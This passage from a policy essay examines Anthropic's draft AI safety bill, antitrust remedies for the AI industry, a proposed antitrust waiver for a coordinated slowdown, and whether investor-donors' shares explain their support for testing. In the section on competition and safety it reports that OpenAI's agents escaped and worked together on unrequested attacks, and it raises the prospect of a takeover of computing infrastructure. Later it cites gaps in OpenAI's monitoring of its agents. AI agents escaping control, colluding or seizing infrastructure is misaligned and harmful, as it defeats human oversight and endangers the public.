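Kalkar and colleagues cite as an example a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress. They say the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of killing 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes the trigger slightly differently, as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the threat must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control.

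These figures are only the threshold for the government to block a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine developers and their frontier models whether or not a model met that threshold. If they found a risk of this size, they would have 72 hours to report it, and the department would then have to convince a federal judge before it could block the model.

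Kalkar and colleagues say that centring evaluation on catastrophic risk favours an agenda that developers have defined. However, Anthropic's figures match those that California's SB 53 had already used to define catastrophic risk. The criticism still has some merit because California based that law on the companies' own safety frameworks.

Suppose a faulty AI system led a state to deny 100,000 people benefits worth $20,000 each. The loss would be $2 billion, twice the amount in the draft. The government still could not use the bill to block the model, because no weapon, cyberattack or loss of control had caused the harm. The victims would have to rely on other laws.

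The draft would leave many of those laws in place. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that it would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but explicitly spare other laws, such as those on child safety. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, the set of proposals behind the draft, also says that federal rules on catastrophic risk should not displace state law on other subjects. Anthropic (2026) added that complying with the federal rules should not make a developer immune from lawsuits. So although the draft reserves one new federal power for catastrophes, it is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to remove rules on present harms.

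The draft bill is better evidence of an incumbent seeking protection from strict rules on catastrophic risk. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. A judge considering a blocking order would have to consider how it might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model in use.

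Anthropic's framework had been more demanding than its draft bill. It suggested licensing and rating evaluators, and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers in important cases. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress first passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft translated the framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

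Much of the public anger came from people who worry about AI catastrophes, whom critics often treat as the incumbents' allies. In this dispute they wanted stricter rules than the incumbent had proposed.

### Harm that leaves nothing to audit

Defenders of capability testing say that it can find risks before they cause harm, which no audit can do. Obermeyer and colleagues needed records of nearly 50,000 patients, many of whom the tool had already treated unfairly. Nobody can wait for comparable data on engineered pandemics. The hypothetical model from the discussion of liability, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, would have a 99 per cent chance of causing no such disaster in ten years. In that case, an auditor looking for past harm would find no sign of the risk.

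This is a convincing reason to test for severe risks before release, but it does not justify neglecting audits, because such a test cannot show how a hospital or an employer will use the product. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to be able to assess both frontier developers and the organisations that use AI, and to cover everyday risks as well as catastrophic ones, so legislators would not have to choose between testing and audits.

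Auditors of benefits systems and testers of frontier models also need some of the same legal support. Both need access to information that developers would prefer to keep private and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. A law that gave these rights only to evaluators of catastrophic risk would make the critics' fears more realistic. Legislators could extend the rights to auditors of deployed systems without weakening capability tests, but developers would have to open their records to many more outsiders.

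## Testing and competition policy

A developer could pass every safety test and audit and still own the data centres that its competitors need. Structural antitrust remedies would address that power directly. They could cost AI investors far more than testing does, so a donor with AI investments who supports testing but never mentions antitrust invites suspicion.

### Remedies that would change the market

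*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud layer. All three also develop AI models or invest in companies that do, so a developer that rents computing power from them is often paying a competitor.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest separating cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a company running data centres could not also sell AI models. They compare this to the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railroads from carrying almost all goods from companies in which they held a stake. A railroad with no cargo of its own had no reason to favour one shipper over another. Separation is also fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden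 business.

Separation would mean breaking up existing companies such as Google. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group that has long wanted to break up the largest technology companies, extended its case to AI in a 2023 report subtitled *Confronting the Monopoly Threat*.

A milder rule would let a cloud company keep its models but require it to offer every customer the same published prices and terms. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this second best. A regulator would have to detect subtle favouritism, and the customers best placed to report it might fear angering a supplier they need.

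Other proposals would restrict partnerships. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, recommends limits on supplier deals and closer scrutiny of mergers between companies at different layers of the AI industry. If a cloud company has 100,000 advanced chips to rent and promises 90,000 of them to a developer it has invested in, every other developer must compete for the remaining 10,000. A cap on such contracts would free some of the chips, but it might also discourage the investment that paid for them. *Antitrust and AI* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues on similar grounds that nothing yet justifies action against partnerships that are advancing AI.

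Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch AI developers. If every developer's model accepted requests in the same format, a firm could move its software from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting it, much as telephone customers can keep their numbers when they change provider.

Governments could also provide computing power themselves. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, Japan was building a public supercomputer for AI companies, and the United States was considering a National AI Research Resource for researchers, a proposal that the AI Now Institute and Data & Society had critiqued in 2021. Narechania and Sitaraman warned that the American version would further entrench the large cloud companies if it simply rented computers from them. They also suggested a cloud cooperative owned by universities, nonprofits and government.

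They doubt that open-weight models can replace these remedies, because the models still run on the same few companies' chips and clouds. A cloud owner can use other people's open work to compete with them, as Amazon did when it built a rival database service on the open-source database MongoDB.

### What an AI investor would lose

Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation when it listed, must pay for a $5 million test every year indefinitely. At a 5 per cent annual discount rate, the tests would reduce its value by $100 million, or less than 0.01 per cent. A structural remedy that reduced the lab's value by 10 per cent would cost shareholders $150 billion. The hypothetical fund with $4 billion in one lab would lose about $270,000 from the tests and $400 million from the remedy. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but even a far smaller effect would exceed the cost of testing.

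The remedies would not all hurt the same shareholders, however.

| Remedy | Cloud company with its own models | Lab that rents its computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Separation or break-up | Has to sell one of the businesses | Stops renting from a direct competitor, but may lose a cloud investor |
| Equal access to the cloud | Cannot favour its own models | Loses if it had a preferred supplier, gains if it did not |
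| Limits on partnerships | Loses investments and guaranteed orders | Loses capital and reserved chips |
| Interoperability | Customers can leave more easily | Customers can leave, but rivals' customers can also arrive |
| Public computing capacity | Loses some customers | Small effect unless new rivals use it |

Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Someone with Anthropic shares therefore has a strong financial reason to oppose limits on such partnerships, but might gain from some of the other rules. A donor whose fortune came from Google would have more reason to fear a break-up.

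A donor might say nothing about antitrust for reasons unrelated to any shares they hold. Organisations that test models for biological risks employ virologists, who know little about mergers. The donor might also believe that more competitors would make AI more dangerous.

People's positions on partnership limits offer a way to distinguish a belief in slower AI development from financial interest. Such limits could slow the leading labs by reducing their access to money and chips, without necessarily creating new rivals. A donor who wanted slower development and had no shares to protect should find them attractive. An Anthropic shareholder who called for slower development but opposed the limits would need to explain why. They might have a good reason, since limits that applied only to American companies could help less careful developers abroad.

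### Whether more competition makes AI less safe

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that commercial incentives can create a "race to the bottom" and that developers should slow down. He considers this urgent because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's escaped agents had shown that many AI systems could work together on attacks nobody had requested. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing infrastructure. He thinks another year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

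*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks (2025)* also argues that race dynamics threaten safe development. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of safety work and would earn $25 million a month. A developer that waits alone gives up $75 million, and some of its customers may never return. If both wait, customers keep using existing models and neither developer falls behind. Each would wait if it could trust the other to wait too.

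A concentrated market makes an agreement easier to reach and check, but developers are still tempted to release early, whether there are two of them or twenty. Amodei wants more coordination even though only a few companies compete at the frontier.

The main reply, from Narechania and Sitaraman, is that powerful companies are harder to regulate. They argue that if governments wait, AI companies will have time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics, making weak rules or none more likely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

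Both sides describe real dangers, and which one matters more depends partly on the remedy. A rule that helps small firms build legal or medical software on existing models increases competition without adding a frontier developer. Much of what Narechania and Sitaraman propose would have this effect. Offering cheap public computing to anyone who wanted to train a frontier model would be riskier, unless those developers had to pass the same tests as incumbents.

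### What competitors may already share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by whether the agreement does more harm than good to competition. An agreement between two developers to share a method for testing biological risks would have a good chance of surviving this review, because better tests could improve their products and the agreement would not fix prices or release dates. In comments published by the Mercatus Center, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists coordination on standards and safety testing among activities that often help competition.

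An agreement to delay new models is much harder to defend, because customers would get fewer improvements. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. A developer that used the same argument to defend a joint slowdown would face the same difficulty. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause.

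Even Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose start-ups compete with the largest labs, accepts some cooperation between AI companies. In comments to the antitrust agencies, a16z (2026) asked for safe harbours covering AI evaluation, open standards and information about misuse, but wanted the agencies to remain highly suspicious of companies that share their future innovation plans. This approach would protect the exchange of test results but leave the slowdown Amodei proposed at legal risk.

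Companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines. The agencies asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. A company can still describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks these and other existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

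Caution can prevent even lawful cooperation between labs. An article in Just Security reports that company lawyers do not find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs. Start-ups may be even more reluctant because they can spend less on legal advice. Clearer guidance could therefore help entrants as well as incumbents.

A safety project's membership can also raise a competition problem. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. CEI, a free-market think tank, quotes a warning that the coalition could violate the Sherman Act. A software company outside the group might reasonably complain if its larger competitors could fix their products first. Anthropic could reply that giving everyone access would have given attackers access too.

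### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on safety cooperation on July 23, 2026, before Amodei published his essay. Banks's office (2026) called it a "narrowly tailored" way for AI companies to share information about threats and coordinate their defences, and noted that existing law already lets companies share information about ordinary cyber threats.

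The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow companies to agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI systems. The sole purpose of any such agreement would have to be reducing specified security risks, including help with weapons, loss of human control and theft by hostile countries. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first, but would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose.

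The bill has two gaps that incumbents could exploit. Its explicit ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts covers information sharing but not agreements to delay, for which the public would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test. The notices would also stay secret, so a challenger might never learn that its largest competitors had agreed to slow down. Congress could extend the ban to agreements to delay and require each notice to be published once it no longer contained dangerous details.

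In his September essay, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate or at least enable these talks "for antitrust reasons". Amodei also said that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. An American waiver would not bind European authorities, and the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

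Sam Altman agreed to bring outside evaluators into OpenAI but did not want to wait for the federal government. He said the company could address safety without legislation or an antitrust exemption (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Officials were hostile to an exemption. On September 15 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel. Some senators were more receptive and had tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation (Gold,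 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They asked for an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

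The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. The companies' public support for the same policy may not be enough, and their several weeks of talks could have been only about testing standards. Even if the subscribers prove an agreement, the damages could be modest. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 per cent less to 10 million people for six months. Each would lose $6, for a total of $60 million, or $180 million after tripling. An injunction that stopped the companies from cooperating could matter far more than the damages.

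On October 7, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse". They proposed a way to structure talks about safety rather than rejecting them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging". Law360 described the exemption as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

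An agreement to slow down would, by itself, be a poor way to exclude rivals. Suppose three incumbents postpone their next models by six months and a challenger outside the agreement is six months behind them. If the challenger keeps working, it will have caught up by the time they release. The incumbents would still benefit, because each could keep selling its current model without fear that the other two would soon offer something better. Customers would wait longer for improvements. To exclude the challenger as well, the incumbents would need a government or an essential supplier to impose the slowdown on it.

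In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei moved closer to compulsory limits. Alongside mandatory testing, he proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself and measures to pace development generally. If the law set the limits, companies would have much less need for an antitrust waiver, because they would not have to agree on the limits among themselves. But a speed limit that applied equally to challengers could preserve the incumbents' lead, which a voluntary pause would not.

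That month the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and objected to letting agencies weigh harm to competition against other social benefits. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. Only one of the seven published answers left room for an exemption. The answers gave the AI companies little support, even though the Chamber represents business.

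### Laws that combine testing and competition

Governments have often pursued testing and competition together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results and directed agencies to promote competition in AI. A draft memorandum that followed called for agencies to test certain AI systems before using them and to avoid purchases that would "improperly entrench incumbents". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it provides little evidence of how well the two goals work together.

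California has gone further in a law still in force. SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI research. SB 1047 had contained a similar plan, so the groups concerned with catastrophic risk that sponsored it were also backing a structural remedy. However, CalCompute is a modest remedy that depends on the legislature for money and would not force any incumbent to sell a business or end a partnership.

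The European Commission enforces both the AI Act's testing requirements and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest digital platforms treat competitors. ACT, a technology trade group, complains in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that some European officials want to extend the Digital Markets Act to AI and cloud services. In Britain, AISI tests frontier models while the Competition and Markets Authority has investigated the cloud market. Customer research for that investigation found that technical barriers were a major obstacle to changing providers.

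Testing and competition policy can reinforce each other. Test results give customers a reason to leave an unsafe developer, and interoperability rules make leaving easier. But the policies can also conflict. If cloud companies had to serve every developer on equal terms, legislators would have to decide whether a company could refuse a developer whose model had failed a dangerous-capability test. Narechania and Sitaraman note that equal-access laws usually allow limited exceptions, and a failed test could be one of them. Developers would then need to pass the test to obtain computing power as well as to sell their models, so incumbents would gain much more from controlling the evaluators.

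## Whether the donors' shares explain their positions

Premise 4 of the critics' argument holds that the donors' shares help to explain their preference for testing. A donor who owns part of Anthropic, pays for capability tests and never mentions cloud partnerships might be protecting an investment, or might believe that an engineered pandemic is the worst thing AI could cause. Outsiders can't observe donors' motives directly, but they can compare what donors and their grantees have done with what they would expect from each motive.

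### What each explanation predicts

| | If the shares drive the position | If fear of catastrophe drives it | What would fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Support for testing begins after the purchase and fades after a sale | Concern comes before the purchase and outlasts a sale | Concern leads the donor to buy shares, which then discourage second thoughts |
| Rules that hurt the donor's company | The donor opposes them | The donor supports them if they reduce the danger | The rules hurt the company's rivals more |
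| Criticism by grantees | Grantees spare the donor's company or lose their grants | Grantees criticise any company they think unsafe | Grantees criticise a rival of the donor's company |

Evidence helps a reader choose between the two explanations only if it fits one better than the other. A grant to an evaluator doesn't help if sincere and self-interested donors are equally likely to make it. But suppose a donor keeps funding a group that calls the donor's own company unsafe, and that 60 per cent of sincere donors would do this but only 20 per cent of self-interested ones. A reader who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance that this donor is sincere at 75 per cent. These percentages are invented, and a real donor may have both motives, in which case premise 4 would be partly true.

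### Whether the fear came before the shares

Moskovitz and Tuna funded work on AI risk before Anthropic existed. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, four years before Anthropic's first large funding round. Their support also continued after they transferred their Anthropic stake in early 2025, since Coefficient made its large grants to Redwood and Epoch after that. This is fairly good evidence against a purely financial motive, though the nonprofit that received the stake may still hold it.

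Moskovitz's recent call for Anthropic and its rivals to slow down is harder to interpret. It may mean that he fears AI, or that he no longer stands to lose money by calling for a slowdown.

Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before he led Anthropic's first large round. But he had already invested in DeepMind, which Google bought that January. Schmidt made his fortune at Google long before he began paying for AI safety research, so timing cannot rule out a financial motive. Anthropic's employees received shares as part of their pay. Some of them probably feared AI for years before they joined, but the shares could still give them a financial reason not to change their minds.

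A long-standing fear of AI also does not fully explain the donors' policy positions. A donor could have worried about AI since 2014 without having any opinion on audits or liability. By the time Congress was considering licences for AI developers in 2023, Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn had already invested in Anthropic. The early grants therefore show that Anthropic shares did not create Moskovitz and Tuna's concern about AI, but not whether the shares affected which policies they supported.

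### What researchers have measured

Academic research on influence over AI policy has mostly examined companies. In 15 of 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel, through which companies shape the problems and solutions that officials consider. Experts named direct advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and donations and gifts in only four. One interviewee said that companies' safety policies and the voluntary commitments they made at the White House in 2023 "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another complained that companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

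These answers fit the interviewees' main worry, weak or missing regulation. But Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they studied only corporate influence on American policy. They acknowledge that other special interests, which would include donors, can affect policy in different ways, but they did not study them. They also did not measure how any policy affected the market. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which paid for the work with gifts from supporters the paper does not name. RAND had accepted large grants from Open Philanthropy the year before the interviews. None of this discredits the findings about industry, but the study is not evidence for or against the donors.

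Abeba Birhane and her colleagues at AIAL worked from documents. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They combined their findings with earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil to list 27 mechanisms of corporate capture, including private meetings with officials, jobs for former regulators and exaggerated claims about technology. Two readers then independently looked for these mechanisms in each of 100 news articles.

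The 249 cases the researchers found depend a good deal on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles they had collected themselves, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The readers also had to interpret the articles. Before discussing their answers, they marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they could not resolve.

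The most common arguments in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is unnecessary red tape (15). A company trying to exclude its rivals with strict rules would be unlikely to argue this way, so the pattern fits shielding better. But AIAL states that the study cannot show whether any of these tactics changed a regulation. The study also does not isolate the influence of investor-donors or measure effects on competition. AIAL's own funders include the MacArthur Foundation and part of the Omidyar Group, which are as clearly interested in AI's present harms as Coefficient is in catastrophic ones.

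*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to American agencies in 40 consultations on AI. The researchers used software to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

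Their civil society category does not distinguish groups funded by AI investors from the rest. A researcher could match the commenters to published grants and check whether the investor-funded groups ask for testing more often than groups that have similar fears but different funders. That comparison would test premise 4 more directly than any of these three studies.

### What the companies lobbied for

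The suspicion that incumbents wanted strict rules had some basis in 2023. Sam Altman had called for a new agency to license AI, which Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called impractical and anti-competitive. The Economist column *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* argued that large technology companies wanted rules that would hold back open-source competitors. When the columnist visited Anthropic, Jack Clark compared the need for global coordination on AI with the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 attempt to put atomic weapons under United Nations control.

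Yet Clark opposed licensing that year. Anthropic asked instead for better evaluations and an auditing framework in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted to a US government agency. Anthropic was therefore promoting testing but resisting licensing, the form of testing most likely to exclude a new company.

Most of the incumbents opposed the binding rules that legislators wrote. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a summary by a critic who wants stronger regulation, records that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for amendments. OpenAI also opposed SB 53, the weaker law that followed, while Anthropic supported it. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it. Trade groups that represent Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Clark criticised it too. OpenAI, Google and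 Meta wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but Anthropic opposed overriding them.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Two much smaller developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, also lobbied against them and persuaded France and Germany to take their side. The small companies may well have feared the cost of the rules. But if the large companies had expected the rules to remove such competitors, they would have had less reason to resist.

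If a testing law cost an incumbent $10 million a year but raised its profits by $50 million because rivals left the market, the incumbent should lobby for it. When most incumbents lobby against a law, they presumably expect compliance to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition. This is evidence against the claim that the law shuts out rivals, although companies can misjudge their interests, and a law that hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic could still help Anthropic.

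The same opposition is not evidence against shielding, because a company that hopes voluntary testing will prevent binding law has reason to oppose such law. It may later support a weak law without having changed its aim. Suppose a light law would cost the company $10 million, a strict one would cost $500 million, and passing the light law would prevent the strict one. If the strict law has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the company's expected loss without the light law is $5 million, which is less than the light law would cost, so it opposes the light law. If the chance rises to 10 per cent, the expected loss is $50 million, and the company supports the light law. Google's preference in 2025 for a light federal framework that overrode state laws is consistent with this reasoning.

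Anthropic's positions on regulation have become stricter over time. In *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, an online forum discussion from the time of SB 1047, a critic complained that the company's policy team seemed to want little beyond voluntary commitments and optional evaluations. The critic credited Amodei, though, with telling the Senate in 2023 that models should have to meet certain standards before release. As late as September 2025, the summary of company positions described Anthropic as opposed to almost any regulation beyond transparency.

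In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency was no longer enough and called for compulsory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. Three weeks earlier it had restored the two models that the government had forced it to withdraw. Anthropic may sincerely want governments to have the power to block models, and it may also prefer a power with published rules to the one it had just experienced.

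Anthropic could also afford stricter rules by then. Its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic changed its position because the danger had grown or because the cost no longer mattered.

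A donor who owned Anthropic shares and cared only about their price would probably want the groups they funded to follow Anthropic's lead. But groups funded by Open Philanthropy sometimes wanted stricter rules than the company did. A RAND scientist circulated a plan for licensing the same year Clark opposed the idea, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking for a weaker bill.

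### The accusation of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Clark, and he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

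Amodei replied that Anthropic had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the largest developers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported the reply and said that many industry critics would agree with Sacks that warnings about AI serve the companies that issue them. The article called the argument less compelling coming from Sacks and Elon Musk, who had AI interests of their own and, in its view, a better way to protect them through their access to the president.

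Amodei's point about the exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would burden start-ups. It is a weaker answer to the concern that the law would burden a challenger about to cross the $500 million revenue threshold. It does not answer the concern about shielding, because SB 53 lets large developers choose their own tests.

On a podcast in March 2026, quoted in MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors. He still called the effect of its policies a form of regulatory capture because it would favour big companies. He was therefore asserting premise 3 of the critics' argument while conceding that premise 4 might be false.

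That August he repeated the original charge and said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn, who reported the exchange, pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That is a fair reply to the idea that regulation always destroys competition, though a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory.

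Joe Grogan, a former adviser to President Trump, extended the charge to corporate giving in the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026). He objected to Claude Corps, a $150 million Anthropic programme that will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, because he expected it to build lasting political influence. Open Philanthropy had faced a similar complaint over the Horizon fellows in Congress. Grogan offered no evidence that the fellows will promote Anthropic's policies, but a nonprofit that depends on free staff from a company has a reason to avoid offending it.

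### Campaign money on both sides

AI investors have also paid for opposing political campaigns. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

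The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at its centre, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei himself gave the network $1 million. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

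Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using either gift to influence elections. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) nevertheless presented the first gift as support for candidates. Even a restricted gift can support candidates indirectly. If a group already planned to spend $20 million on public education, a gift of that amount for education would free $20 million of its other money for campaigns. The restriction has more effect if the group would otherwise have spent less on education.

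The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the networks spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

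Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political giving before the midterms at more than $180 million. That total combines donors on both sides, so it doesn't show what the industry wanted. The split among donors also disproves the simplest version of premise 4, in which owning AI shares leads people to support testing, because Andreessen and Horowitz are AI investors too and they paid to oppose the kind of state law that Bores had written.

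The narrower claim that investors favour whatever rules suit the particular companies they own remains plausible. Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that prefer to avoid new rules, while Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer and may gain customers when safety becomes a political issue. Anthropic's political donations are therefore consistent with both financial interest and concern about safety, as would be a donation to Public First by an Anthropic shareholder.

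### When grantees criticise a lab

The Center for AI Safety has acted against Anthropic's commercial interest. In November 2026, before Anthropic's stock market listing, the center organised a statement that called it "not a safe AI company" and drew more than 1,000 signatures. If such criticism had lowered the company's $1.5 trillion valuation by 1 per cent, shareholders would have lost $15 billion.

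Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to the center evidently did not secure lasting loyalty. But Moskovitz and Tuna had given up their Anthropic stake well before the statement appeared, so the episode cannot show how much criticism they would have accepted as shareholders.

SaferAI is a better test because Tallinn is its main funder. It repeatedly cut Anthropic's rating, which a donor protecting his shares would not have wanted. But Anthropic still ranked first, so the ratings could embarrass the company and also help it win customers from competitors.

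METR, which Tallinn has helped fund, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents had gaps. The report is good evidence of METR's independence from OpenAI but little evidence about the influence of Tallinn's shares, because Tallinn, as an Anthropic investor, could profit from bad news about Anthropic's main rival. METR's mild disagreement with Anthropic the next month is better evidence on that question.

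All these criticisms are that a lab took too little care, which is what a donor afraid of catastrophe would expect a grantee to look for. They show that the groups can take investor money and still criticize labs on the subject they were set up to study. They cannot show whether the same donors would pay for a campaign to limit Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, which would be a much harder test.

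### Influence without instructions

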